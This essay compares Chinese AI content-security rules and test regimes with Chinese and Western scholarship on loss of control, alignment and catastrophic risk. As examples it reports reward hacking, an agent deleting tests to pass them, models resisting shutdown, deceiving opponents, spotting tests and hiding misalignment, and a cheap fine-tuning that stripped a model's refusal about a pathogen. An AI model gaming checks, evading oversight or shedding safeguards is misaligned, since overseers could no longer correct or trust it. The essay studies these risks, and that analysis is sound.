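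Articles 17 and 20 also show what the regulator is guarding against. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Article 20 allows the Cyberspace Administration to have other agencies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it.

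Whether Article 17 applies depends on a service's influence over the public. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, instead placed special duties on companies that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a rough proxy for the model's capability. Regulators would look at a weak chatbot with a hundred million users under Article 17, and at a very capable model under the order even if nobody outside the laboratory could use it.

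### Thirty-one risks and how companies test for them

Article 4 is too general for an engineer to test against. The national standards committee for cybersecurity, known as TC260, supplied the details in February 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which has an annex of 31 risks in training data and generated content. The 2025 national standard also lists 31, in five groups that follow the order of Article 4. The minimum numbers in the table come from that standard's appendix on testing.

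| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | None set |
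| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, use of a likeness, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 | None set |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 | None set |

Most of the risks in the annex are ordinary legal harms. Only 8 of the 31 are in the first group, and some of those, such as terrorism and pornography, would appear on most countries' lists. The keyword rules give much more weight to politics and public order. They require at least 1,600 keywords for the first group and 900 for discrimination, so the first group accounts for 64 percent of the required keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks. The company must keep at least 10,000 keywords in total and update the library every week.

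Testing begins before training, when a company samples each source of data. If more than 5 percent of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use it. The company then filters the data it has collected. Human checkers examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

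The company then tests the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it updates monthly. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the figure applies to the model's raw output before any other filter. A pass rate suits risks such as insults and copied paragraphs, but it would be a poor test for instructions for making a pathogen, where one accurate answer might be enough to cause harm.

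A company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political. The Standardization Administration of China requires the model to refuse only questions that are plainly extreme or plainly meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. So the company needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should not. The second bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. In effect, the model has to discuss the political system without creating any of the risks in the first group.

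The 2025 standard ranks higher than the 2024 document, but ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes it as largely a copy and points out that it is a recommended standard with no binding force. Its effect is probably greater than that status suggests, because it supports the filing process and a company that wants approval for a public chatbot has a reason to follow it.

The list of risks changed less than the text around it. The 2025 standard includes instructions to check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and adds rules for models that run on a user's own device. Its main text no longer bans training on information that the authorities have blocked. The 2024 clause in which TC260 told companies to watch for long-term risks is also gone. It advised caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and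 mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. Even in 2024, that clause had no test attached, and none of the 31 listed risks named these dangers. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably fall under "other content" that the law prohibits.

### Rumour as an offence

TC260 took its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from rules on online content that predate ChatGPT. The rules list eleven illegal types and nine unhealthy ones. One illegal type is rumours (谣言, *yaoyan*) that disturb the economic and social order. Under the law on public security penalties, police can detain someone for up to ten days, without a trial, for spreading rumours to disturb public order.

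The Criminal Law is stricter about false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies. A person who invents such a report and spreads it online, or passes on one they know is false, faces up to three years in prison if it seriously disturbs social order, and up to seven if the consequences are serious. Another article lists spreading rumours as one way of inciting people to subvert state power.

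Police soon applied this body of law to generative AI. In May 2023 police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man for using ChatGPT to write several versions of a false story about a train killing nine construction workers. More than twenty accounts had posted the story, which had drawn some 15,000 clicks. The case did not involve copyright, personal data or anyone's reputation, so most of the mainstream list of legal harms would not have covered it.

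English-speaking researchers use "misinformation" for false information in general and "disinformation" for the deliberate kind. Neither is usually an offence in itself. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal, and the justices in the majority agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. American law generally imposes liability for a false statement only when it amounts to a more specific wrong, such as fraud or defamation. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including those from disinformation, but most false statements remain lawful there too.

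A rumour in the Chinese sense is a falsehood that threatens order. The standard's annex lists "false and harmful information" in its first group, next to separatism, and classes it as illegal and unhealthy, but it puts plain inaccuracy in the last group, which is not classed that way. A chatbot that gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol is merely inaccurate, while one that falsely reports a burst dam has probably produced false and harmful information.

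The police or the government department that a report concerns must also usually decide whether it is false, often within hours. This is sensible when the report describes a train crash that never happened, but much less so when it describes a failure by the same department.

### What Chinese, European and American rules name

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares how governments and companies describe AI risks. Based on a line-by-line reading of eight government documents and sixteen company policies, it sorts the risks into four levels of detail, with 45 categories at the third and 314 at the fourth.

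Five Chinese documents, including the Interim Measures and the TC260 requirements, named 23 of the 45 categories. The Interim Measures alone named 20. The European Union's AI Act and its data protection law also named 23, but the AI Act attached binding requirements to only 7. For the United States, the researchers used Biden's executive order and counted 20 categories in a caption but 16 in the text. They also wrote that all three governments shared seven categories but listed ten, including privacy violations, discrimination, automated decisions, unfair market practices and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

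China and Europe named the same number of categories, and quite a few of them overlapped. Only the Chinese rules included "disrupting social order", which covers subverting state authority and damaging state interests. Among the companies, only DeepSeek and Baidu mentioned it in their policies. The Chinese rules also stood out for naming damage to dignity, honour and reputation, partly because the researchers did not include ordinary law, under which Americans can sue for defamation.

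They also left out Western companies' policies on what they will do if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so the comparison is better evidence about prohibited uses than about catastrophic risk. It also dates from 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and before China's national standard came later that year.

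### The case for content security

This framing can become broad. In *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险*, published in the management journal *Science and Management*, doctoral student Guo Jianan (2026) identifies four kinds of "content security" risk. The first is the mass production of false information. The second is "information pollution", in which repetitive, low-quality text crowds out everything else. The third is bias that narrows what people think, and the fourth is the "hidden power" of whoever decides what a model shows and leaves out.

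Guo attributes this to speed and scale. Forgers used to need time and skill, but a model can imitate a style in seconds. Social media platforms then recommend whatever holds people's attention, and phones deliver it at any hour. False text may also get into the training data for the next model, which may then repeat it in its answers. Digital Economy (2026), a Chinese magazine, makes the same point about "data poisoning" and warns that realistic fakes can shift public opinion.

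One of Guo's examples is a 2025 video in which a business used a fake of the singer Deng Ziqi (G.E.M.) to wish it luck at its opening. Guo recognises a civil claim over her likeness and reputation, but also says that the fake caused panic and damaged trust in information generally. It is hard to believe that a greeting for a business opening caused much panic. Some of Guo's evidence is also weak. Guo credits *MIT Technology Review* with an experiment in which nearly 48 percent of people failed to spot fake headlines written by AI, but the footnote leads to a newsletter post about a "weird rat" and fake science.

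The case for putting these harms first does not depend on Guo's figures. False reports are already common, while a system that escapes human control and causes a disaster is still mostly a forecast. False reports also do their damage within hours, often before a court could hear a case. During an earthquake or an epidemic, a convincing fake can send people towards danger or keep them from treatment. The harm is also spread across so many people that private lawsuits won't deter it, since someone who loses an afternoon to a hoax is unlikely to sue. Public regulation therefore has a role, which Western governments partly accept, at least for elections and public health.

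Guo's remedies are mostly administrative. Guo proposes new statutes on AI, algorithms and content, and three grades of risk based on a product's function, number of users and social influence. Algorithms would undergo technical checks when companies file them. Companies would also audit themselves, outside auditors would check the results, and the government would make spot inspections. Bad results could lead to restrictions on a product or its removal.

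### Protecting the public and protecting the government

Critics object that this framing equates protecting the public with protecting the government from criticism. Introducing its translation of the standard's May 2024 draft, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the text mainly targeted content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and listed hate speech and defamation beside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The centre noted the same mixture in a draft standard for training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, which covers people's physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also censorship of content that shows China in an unflattering light. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* also describes some of the Chinese categories as censorship, and adds that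 a longer list of risks isn't necessarily better.

In practice, officials policing rumours may suppress a warning that turns out to be true. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about what he took to be cases of SARS. They were early cases of Covid-19. The public might have been better off believing the people punished for spreading this "rumour", according to a commentary posted later that month on the Supreme People's Court's social media account. The commentary's proposed standard was tolerance for reports that are broadly true, made without malice and not seriously harmful. Li died of the disease in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March.

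People who hold the state-security view reject the objection's division between the public and the state. Guo writes that content security concerns ideological security, effective government and the public interest together, and the National Security Law likewise links the people's security to political security. China's constitution protects freedom of speech but bars citizens from using their freedoms to harm the interests of the state, society or the collective. On this view, a campaign to discredit the government during a disaster hurts the people who depend on it for rescue.

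That answer is fair when the campaign is false, and more so if a foreign power is running it. It doesn't help with Li's case, in which the warning served the public and embarrassed officials. A rule could separate the two cases based on whether a statement is false and whether it is likely to hurt anyone. The annex requires neither for "harming the national image", so an accurate answer about a famine or a corrupt minister could count as a risk.

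Guo warns that a teaching assistant for political education trained mainly on official documents and mainstream media may put too much weight on "political correctness" and neglect disputed history and students' real concerns. Models that favour "safe" and "mainstream" answers silence other views, and teachers and students may lose the habit of critical thinking. Yet Guo also wants regulators to build core socialist values into the governance of AI, and doesn't explain how a company could comply without producing the kind of assistant Guo warns about.

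## Chinese scholars who write about catastrophe, loss of control and alignment

Some Chinese scholars write about machines that nobody can stop, and a few write about human extinction. Most are philosophers, computer scientists or specialists in security or international relations, and they tend to publish outside law journals. They discuss catastrophe alongside unemployment, bias and lost privacy, so a reader can't always tell which they fear most.

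Zeng Yi, who directs a centre on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He thought six months was too short to deal with the risks, but better than nothing. He considered AI a threat on the level of climate change and thought it might be more urgent.

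Philosophers have since written about the subject in leading Chinese journals. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, published in *中国社会科学* (*Social Sciences in China*), Yang Qingfeng (2025) of Fudan University argues against the view that AI will progress smoothly from narrow systems to general ones and then to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Yang expects breaks as tools turn into agents and agents turn into beings with knowledge of their own. Yang (2026) returned to superintelligence with colleagues in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, for a forum at that year's World AI Conference.

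### An AI Chernobyl

Weng Chunlu, the Party School doctoral student who summarised Liu Yanhong's worries about foreign models, asks in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025) how to prevent AI's equivalent of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. He works out in unusual detail what the law might do. He published the article in the policy journal *China Soft Science*, with funding from a state project on the legal side of national security. His affiliation and funding suggest that scholars can write about loss of control over AI within Party institutions and with state support.

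Weng starts from two Western works, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The paper's running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its cameras instead of cleaning. Weng wrongly describes this as a simulation, but he correctly concludes that a system can meet its training goal by doing something its designers never wanted. He connects this with Bostrom's warning about self-improving machines.

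He then complains that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social matter and designs general institutions to govern it. This criticism fits much of the mainstream legal literature, but it is less fair to Bostrom, who wrote a book about the extreme case.

Weng's title refers to the stages at which people deal with a risk. In the ordinary "second-order" approach, officials watch a danger develop and then choose measures based on the harm they expect. Weng adds one stage before these two and one after. Suppose an AI system runs a city's electricity supply. Under the ordinary approach, officials would step in when the supply became unstable and choose measures based on how bad a blackout they expected. Weng would have them begin earlier, by studying how such a system makes decisions and who built it, and continue after the power returned, because some of the damage may appear only years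 later.

He gives two reasons for treating AI differently from other risks. People and AI systems reach conclusions so differently that neither can fully follow the other, so a doctor may be unable to see why a diagnostic system treats a rare symptom as important. AI can also act before anyone has time to object. A self-driving car can identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake in a tenth of a second, and an error in the first step directly affects how the car moves. Training may then reinforce the error, and several systems acting together may behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from any one of them.

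In Weng's worst case, AI escapes human control, and social order, technology and values all collapse. He wants legislators to treat this as certain rather than unlikely. This seems a mistake, because legislators who treat a disaster as certain have no way to decide how much to spend on preventing it or how to rank it against other disasters. They also don't need certainty to justify very strict laws, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths amounts to a million expected deaths.

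Much of the article has little to do with disasters like Chernobyl. Weng also wants taxes on AI systems that use too much electricity, payments for the ethical harms of earlier models, and certificates for the proportion of human teachers in a kindergarten. He says these would stop one generation from passing its risks to the next. They may be good ideas, but safety researchers don't use "catastrophe" to describe problems like a shortage of human teachers in kindergartens.

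Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against comparing AI with nuclear technology at all, and criticize scholars and policymakers who would model global AI governance on nuclear controls. Su and Jia say the comparison exaggerates the similarities between two disruptive technologies and hides differences in how they work and what effects they have. It also encourages people to see AI as a second Cold War between two powers and to forget everyone else. The Cold War criticism mostly doesn't apply to Weng's metaphor, since he is writing about accidents rather than arms races. The criticism about technical differences does apply, because anyone with the files can copy a model, whereas a reactor stays where it was built.

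### Which of Weng's proposals could become law

Weng would grade AI systems by how complex their reasoning is and what they can do. A model that writes code on its own would count as high-risk and face a monthly "cognitive audit". That category is now far too wide, since almost any general-purpose chatbot can write code. A workable law would name narrower abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid, and make companies test for them. The audits are a bigger problem, because Weng wants auditors to examine a model's underlying reasoning as well as its answers. Nobody can reliably examine the reasoning of a large model, so the audit would probably be one more test of its answers.

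Some Chinese legal scholars support grading itself. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences includes licences for high-risk AI activities, and a draft by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law would govern advanced systems more closely. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

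Robots that can act in the physical world would need a deposit proportional to the greatest damage they could do. Many governments ask mining companies for a similar deposit to pay for site cleanup. A deposit could work for a warehouse robot, because an insurer can estimate the worst accident it might cause. For a system that could kill millions, a deposit large enough to cover the damage would amount to a ban, and a smaller one would leave most of the damage uncovered.

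The physical cut-off is the easiest proposal to write into law. Lifts and factory machines already have emergency stops. Weng wants important AI systems to have a safety device that doesn't depend on their software. He also wants cities to keep a simple offline version of any AI that runs essential services, so that they could shut off the main system without losing water and electricity. These rules are sensible for equipment in a known place, but they would not stop an agent that had already copied itself to a server in another country.

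Weng doesn't mention that the operators at Chernobyl did press the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had a design flaw, and lowering them seems to have increased the reaction for the first few seconds. Regulators would therefore have to test an AI cut-off under the conditions in which people would need it.

Weng also wants an AI to have a built-in rule that it will be destroyed if it gets out of control, so that it restrains itself before that happens. This treats the AI rather like a criminal whom the law can deter. A system that pursues goals and understands that being destroyed would thwart them has a reason to behave well, but it has just as good a reason to hide its behaviour or disable the mechanism that would destroy it. Safety researchers have worried about such evasion for years, and relying on the threat could make it worse.

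Weng would let any region that detected an extreme risk freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until safety checks were complete. He doesn't say who would give the order or which systems count as similar. No country can enforce such an order abroad, and a government might raise a false alarm to shut down a rival's industry. A looser version, in which national AI regulators shared warnings but acted separately, is more plausible. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the United States did so two days later, each under its own law. But unlike aviation regulators, who know where every airliner is, AI regulators would have no list of the copies of a model that its developer has released for download.

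The last proposal is lifelong liability for the developers of a system that causes an extreme accident. Chinese lawyers would recognise the idea, because since 2014 the people in charge of a construction project have been responsible for its quality throughout the building's design life. But a construction project has a few named people in charge, whereas hundreds of engineers may work on a model, and outsiders may retrain it after release. A statute would need to specify which managers are responsible and when someone else's changes end their liability.

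Weng gives the best argument against relying on this remedy. He writes that small errors by several people can combine until nobody can trace the cause, and that punishing someone afterwards cannot undo the failure of a whole system. He hopes the threat of liability will make companies more careful at the design stage. It probably would, but it would do less to restrain a company that expected any major disaster to bankrupt it.

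### Extinction at the end of a scale

Yao and Zhang (2024) use the term "existential risk" (生存性风险) itself in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Both work at Fudan University, one at its development institute and the other in international relations. Their article appeared in a technical journal published by a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that also makes military electronics.

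Yao and Zhang say that existential risk depends on general AI and then superintelligence being developed, and that obstacles to both remain. They trace most of the present risk to AI goals that deviate from what people wanted, and say this has already caused social problems with algorithms and employment. The most extreme risk they describe is human extinction, which they link partly to changes in warfare and the climate.

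Few Western safety researchers would count a biased algorithm or a lost job as an existential risk, even a small one. Yao and Zhang apparently include them because they have the same cause as the worst outcome, a system with the wrong goal. A recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on an app, and makes them miserable, does have a badly chosen goal. But it doesn't follow that correcting today's systems will make future ones safe, because a company can usually notice a bad recommendation system and change it, while in the existential case nobody would have the chance to.

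Yao and Zhang also refer to war and climate, which leaves open the possibility of extinction without a machine seizing power. For example, governments might use AI to speed up military decisions, and a misunderstanding could then escalate into nuclear war even if every system did what its operators asked. Yao and Zhang propose coordinating development with security, a standard phrase in Chinese policy, and combining governance with technical safeguards. They also want international cooperation to narrow the gap between developed and developing countries, a condition that Western writers on extinction mention less often.

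### What has escaped control

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, covers so many situations that two writers who warn about it can have entirely different concerns.

| Where the word appears | What has escaped control | Would switching the system off help? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal writing on generated content | Output that comes from abilities nobody planned | Yes |
| Writing on AI agents | An agent's perception of its surroundings | Yes |
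| Writing on foreign models | A system that handles Chinese data outside Chinese supervision | Yes, but its owner is abroad |
| Official warnings about weapons | Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Not after someone has learned it |
| Western safety research | A system that people cannot supervise or correct | Yes, if anyone still could |

The first use in the table comes from the Beijing Institute of Technology article *Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The article proposes a feedback system that keeps evaluating the content and adjusting to it, which makes sense if the problem is an unexpected answer. For example, a company might find that its customer service chatbot can also write convincing blackmail letters. Nobody planned this ability, but the company can still filter the letters or withdraw the chatbot.

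Zheng (2026), in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, writes about agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Zheng lists a danger at each of three stages: an agent's perception goes out of control, its decisions break norms and its execution becomes disorderly. Zheng uses 失控 ("loss of control") only for perception, while a safety researcher would more likely use the term for execution, when the agent is already acting and someone may need to stop it.

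Li Qiang directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In December 2025, he tried to clarify the term "loss of control" in an entry for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, a bilingual publication of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li says that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, and that people usually define control and then treat its absence as loss of control.

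Li distinguishes between a system failing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. He defines AI as out of control in either case, if it does not operate according to the goals people expect or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. He draws partly on the official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a future system that copies itself and competes with people for power.

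The "or" makes the definition very broad. An agent that deletes software tests in order to pass them would count as out of control under the first half, even if its user could stop it with one click. Safety researchers would usually call that misalignment and keep "loss of control" for cases closer to the second half of Li's definition. His broader definition helps catch problems early, while someone can still fix them. But a government using it could report thousands of "loss of control" incidents even if people had been able to stop the machine every time.

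### Two tests from the law of war

Li then suggests borrowing two tests from international law that help courts decide whether a state is responsible for the actions of an armed group it supports in another country.

The stricter test is "effective control". The International Court of Justice applied it in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contra rebels. The court found that providing money, weapons and training was not enough to make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. Li says the test requires proof of direct orders, which is a little too narrow, because in a later case the court accepted either instructions or effective control over each operation.

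The looser test is "overall control", which the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state need not have ordered any particular attack.

Li proposes replacing the armed group in the legal tests with "the AI system". A company or a user would presumably replace the state. In the case of the agent that deletes the tests, the company that runs it has overall control because it paid for the agent, trained it, gave it tools and planned its work. But the company lacks effective control over the deletion because nobody told the agent to delete anything. This distinction is useful to a judge who must decide whether to hold the company liable.

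Li's two tests are much less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the system is safe. Both determine whether a state was involved closely enough in a group's actions to be responsible for them, while the engineer needs to know whether people can stop the system now. An agent's supervisor might be able to stop it at any moment, yet fail the effective control test because they never ordered the harmful act. Conversely, a hacker who orders an agent to copy itself to ten thousand computers and attack a hospital would pass the test, but may have no way to stop the agent afterward.

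Requiring effective control for liability could also reward bad behaviour, because a company could reduce its liability by giving vague instructions and not checking the results closely. States have the same incentive when they use armed groups as proxies. An overall control test would be harder to evade, since a company can hardly deny having trained and equipped its own model.

Weng's article brings out a further difference. When a state escapes responsibility for a massacre, prosecutors can still try the fighters who carried it out. But an AI system has no legal personality and nothing to lose in a trial, so if its developer also escapes responsibility, there may be nobody left to hold to account.

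Military law has a closer analogy. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes, even without ordering them, if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Courts also ask about "effective control" here, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A regulator could similarly ask whether an AI company can detect that its system is about to cause harm and stop it in time. The comparison works quite well for prevention but fails for punishment, since soldiers, unlike AI systems, may obey because they fear prison.

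In an article that a Chinese university journal translated in 2026, Federico Cugurullo, a geographer in Dublin, calls the idea of AI out of control a myth that treats software as if it were a person. He says a few powerful groups still control how AI is made and spread, and the public has little say. This is a good objection to anyone who blames "the AI" for a company's choices. It doesn't rule out loss of control, because a handful of companies could decide what everyone else gets to use and still be unable to stop one of their own systems.

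### Whose values

Chinese writers use "value alignment" (价值对齐) for at least three aims: getting AI to do what people intend, obey the law, and uphold socialist core values. The philosopher Xu Yingjin, in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, finds the usual definitions rather vague. He says the original motive is easy to understand, because hardly anyone wants AI to escape its users' control and harm them. But people disagree about values, so there is no single "human behaviour" for a machine to match.

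Xu wants AI to keep the harmless assumptions that distinguish cultures and drop harmful prejudices. He defines a prejudice as an assumption held despite obvious counterexamples. By this definition, whether a system is prejudiced depends on how it handles evidence rather than which opinions it expresses. An officially approved opinion could therefore be a prejudice too, which might be a problem for censors. Xu doubts that large language models such as DeepSeek's can drop prejudices while keeping harmless assumptions, because their designers concentrate on matching outward behaviour.

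Lawyers have also written about alignment. Tang Linyao wrote in *Oriental Law* in 2024 about using company law to promote trustworthy and aligned models, and Han Xuzhi set out a rule-of-law approach to alignment in *中国法律评论* in 2025. Neither title contains the word "risk", so neither article would have been included in the sample of twelve abstracts.

Zheng divides the problem into how to align an agent and which values to align it with. Engineers would build systems that recognise values and adjust to them, while ethicists would write rules for particular situations and principles that put people first. The law would define alignment in legal terms, set the standard for it and improve the methods for assessing it. The legislature would therefore be partly responsible for choosing the values. A system that met the legal standard would presumably count as aligned even when it refused to do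 what its user wanted.

A more ambitious argument is that alignment can itself be a method of regulation. Most Chinese rules set out what companies' systems may not do, and officials punish failures afterwards. If developers trained their systems to follow the values behind the rules, regulators would have fewer failures to pursue. They would also have some protection against systems that act too quickly for anyone to check each step. Supporters want to write alignment into a future AI law, with tests before release, regular reports from the companies that build the most advanced models and a commission with the power to inspect them. Shenzhen is already developing a municipal standard for the value alignment of pre-trained models.

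This argument is close to Western safety research, because its supporters worry about models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down, as well as about discrimination and hate speech. It also faces the same difficulty, which is that a model that recognises a test may behave well only while inspectors are watching. A certificate of alignment could then give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

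Supporters of alignment as regulation accept that societies disagree about values, and they want the public to help choose them. In China, the Interim Measures have already chosen some of these values by requiring generative AI to uphold core socialist values. Ma Chuan used alignment in this political sense in a 2025 article in *Ideological and Theoretical Education* on aligning China's "sovereign AI" with those values. Advertisers use the term in the same way. The University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) quotes marketing for Faxin, a legal language model from the People's Court Press, which promises "a correct political orientation, public opinion guidance, and value alignment".

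Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help write a complaint that a local official has taken bribes. If alignment means following the user's intentions, the chatbot writes the most persuasive complaint it can. If it means following the law, the chatbot still helps, because China's constitution gives citizens the right to make complaints against officials, but it refuses to invent evidence. If it means upholding core socialist values, a cautious company may train the chatbot to refuse or tone down the accusation, in case the text harms the national image. The company would consider a refusal aligned, but the user would consider it misaligned. None of these responses shows whether the company could stop the chatbot if it began to act on its own.

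Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, fear that alignment will reverse and people will adapt their values to the machines. This begins when a model appears to share human values and people stop checking whether it does. They learn to phrase their questions, and then their thoughts, in ways the system handles well, and eventually neglect whatever a machine cannot calculate. In this account, people would lose control gradually, even if the machines never rebelled or had goals of their own.

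Sun and Wang, who are philosophers, respond by treating people and AI as two subjects that deserve mutual respect, an idea loosely related to the 2017–2019 debate among Chinese lawyers about machines as legal subjects. They also want strict limits on a system's lifespan, abilities, computing power and influence. Mutual respect is hard to reconcile with deliberately limiting the lifespan of one of the subjects, though Sun and Wang say that equality applies only at the level of ideas. The limits on abilities and computing power look more useful than the limit on lifespan, since a dangerous system might do its harm within hours.

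Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) argue in *The goal of AI value alignment* that alignment should aim at values all humanity shares, rather than the user's wishes or the values of any particular community. For superintelligent systems, they say, this choice could decide whether humanity survives. They choose "natural justice", which they take from the game theorist Ken Binmore and define as a strategy for a game that repeats without a fixed end. A player cooperates in the first round, and after that rewards those who behaved properly in the previous round and punishes those who didn't. A player who has cheated makes up for it by cooperating in the next round, whatever the others did.

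Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose each player earns 3 points a round when both cooperate. A player who cheats earns 5 in that round, but 0 in the next while making amends and taking the punishment. Cooperating for two rounds earns 6 points, while cheating and then making amends earns 5. Gan and Peng also require cooperation to be stable (nobody gains by changing strategy alone), efficient (no one could do better without someone else doing worse) and fair (the players' gains are equal after weighting).

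Gan and Peng expect that people all over the world would choose natural justice if they voted on it, although they haven't held a vote or a survey. They raise a bigger difficulty themselves when they ask whether AI would still treat people justly if it became so powerful that nothing people did could affect the outcome. In the invented game, such a system could cheat in both rounds and earn 10 points, because nobody could punish it. They leave the question for further research.

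## Western safety research, Western law journals and whether the difference is one of country or discipline

Western safety researchers start with roughly the problem that Gan and Peng end on, a system that nobody can punish or correct. They fear that it could pursue goals its developers never intended, that people might not notice in time, and that nobody could repair the damage.

### Wrong goals and weak oversight

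Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, explains the problem to other lawyers in *Algorithmic Black Swans* with the example of an AI system that manages energy use at water treatment plants. If its only goal is to use less energy, it may cut off the plants' power altogether, which is the fault of whoever wrote the goal. But even a system with a well-written goal could learn to shut plants down when no operator would notice, because trainers can only reward or punish what they see.

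*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, covers two more ideas. The "orthogonality thesis" is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so making it more intelligent won't by itself improve its goals. "Instrumental convergence" means that systems with very different goals would benefit from some of the same steps. A system that sells shoes and one that searches for cancer drugs would both do better with more money, more computing power and nobody switching them off. A developer could therefore build something that resists shutdown without meaning to. However, this reasoning applies to systems that plan persistently towards a goal, and it doesn't show that training will produce such systems.

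Training has produced at least some of the relevant behaviour. Kolt mentions an AI agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy that unexpectedly learned to deceive and manipulate its human opponents. Diplomacy players routinely lie to each other, so this is only modest evidence about systems built for other tasks. But it suggests that training a system to win can give it skills that nobody chose to teach it.

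The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest thing the field has to an official summary. The governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The experts judged that current systems could not yet escape human control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. They also reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite 2025 studies with the same finding, and others in which models at times concealed their misalignment. These behaviours make testing before release less informative, including the question banks that Chinese companies have to use.

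The fear of permanent damage applies to misuse as well as misalignment. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help someone obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, but after the researchers spent about $200 on further training, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues concede that getting the instructions isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Still, anyone could download a leading open model of the time, a file of about 140 gigabytes, in little more than an hour, and a developer can't recall the copies.

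Kolt doubts that the threat of damages would make companies careful, because companies don't pay for harms that they spread across a whole society. Suppose a hypothetical company with $100 billion in assets releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth as much. It would have far too little reason to spend money on prevention, even if the courts worked perfectly.

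### Present harms

Many Western researchers think this attention to future systems reduces companies' accountability for what they already do. After the March 2023 open letter called for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two coauthors published a reply complaining that the letter left out exploited workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. These concerns closely resemble those in Chinese law journals.

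Kolt replies that policymakers are responsible for addressing both kinds of harm, and that well-documented problems such as bias already get far more resources than threats to infrastructure or democratic institutions. Kolt also counts some present harms as misalignment, including racially biased predictions of reoffending and medical chatbots that promoted self-harm. Yao and Zhang do much the same when they place biased algorithms and extinction on a single scale, and Kolt's argument has the same weakness.

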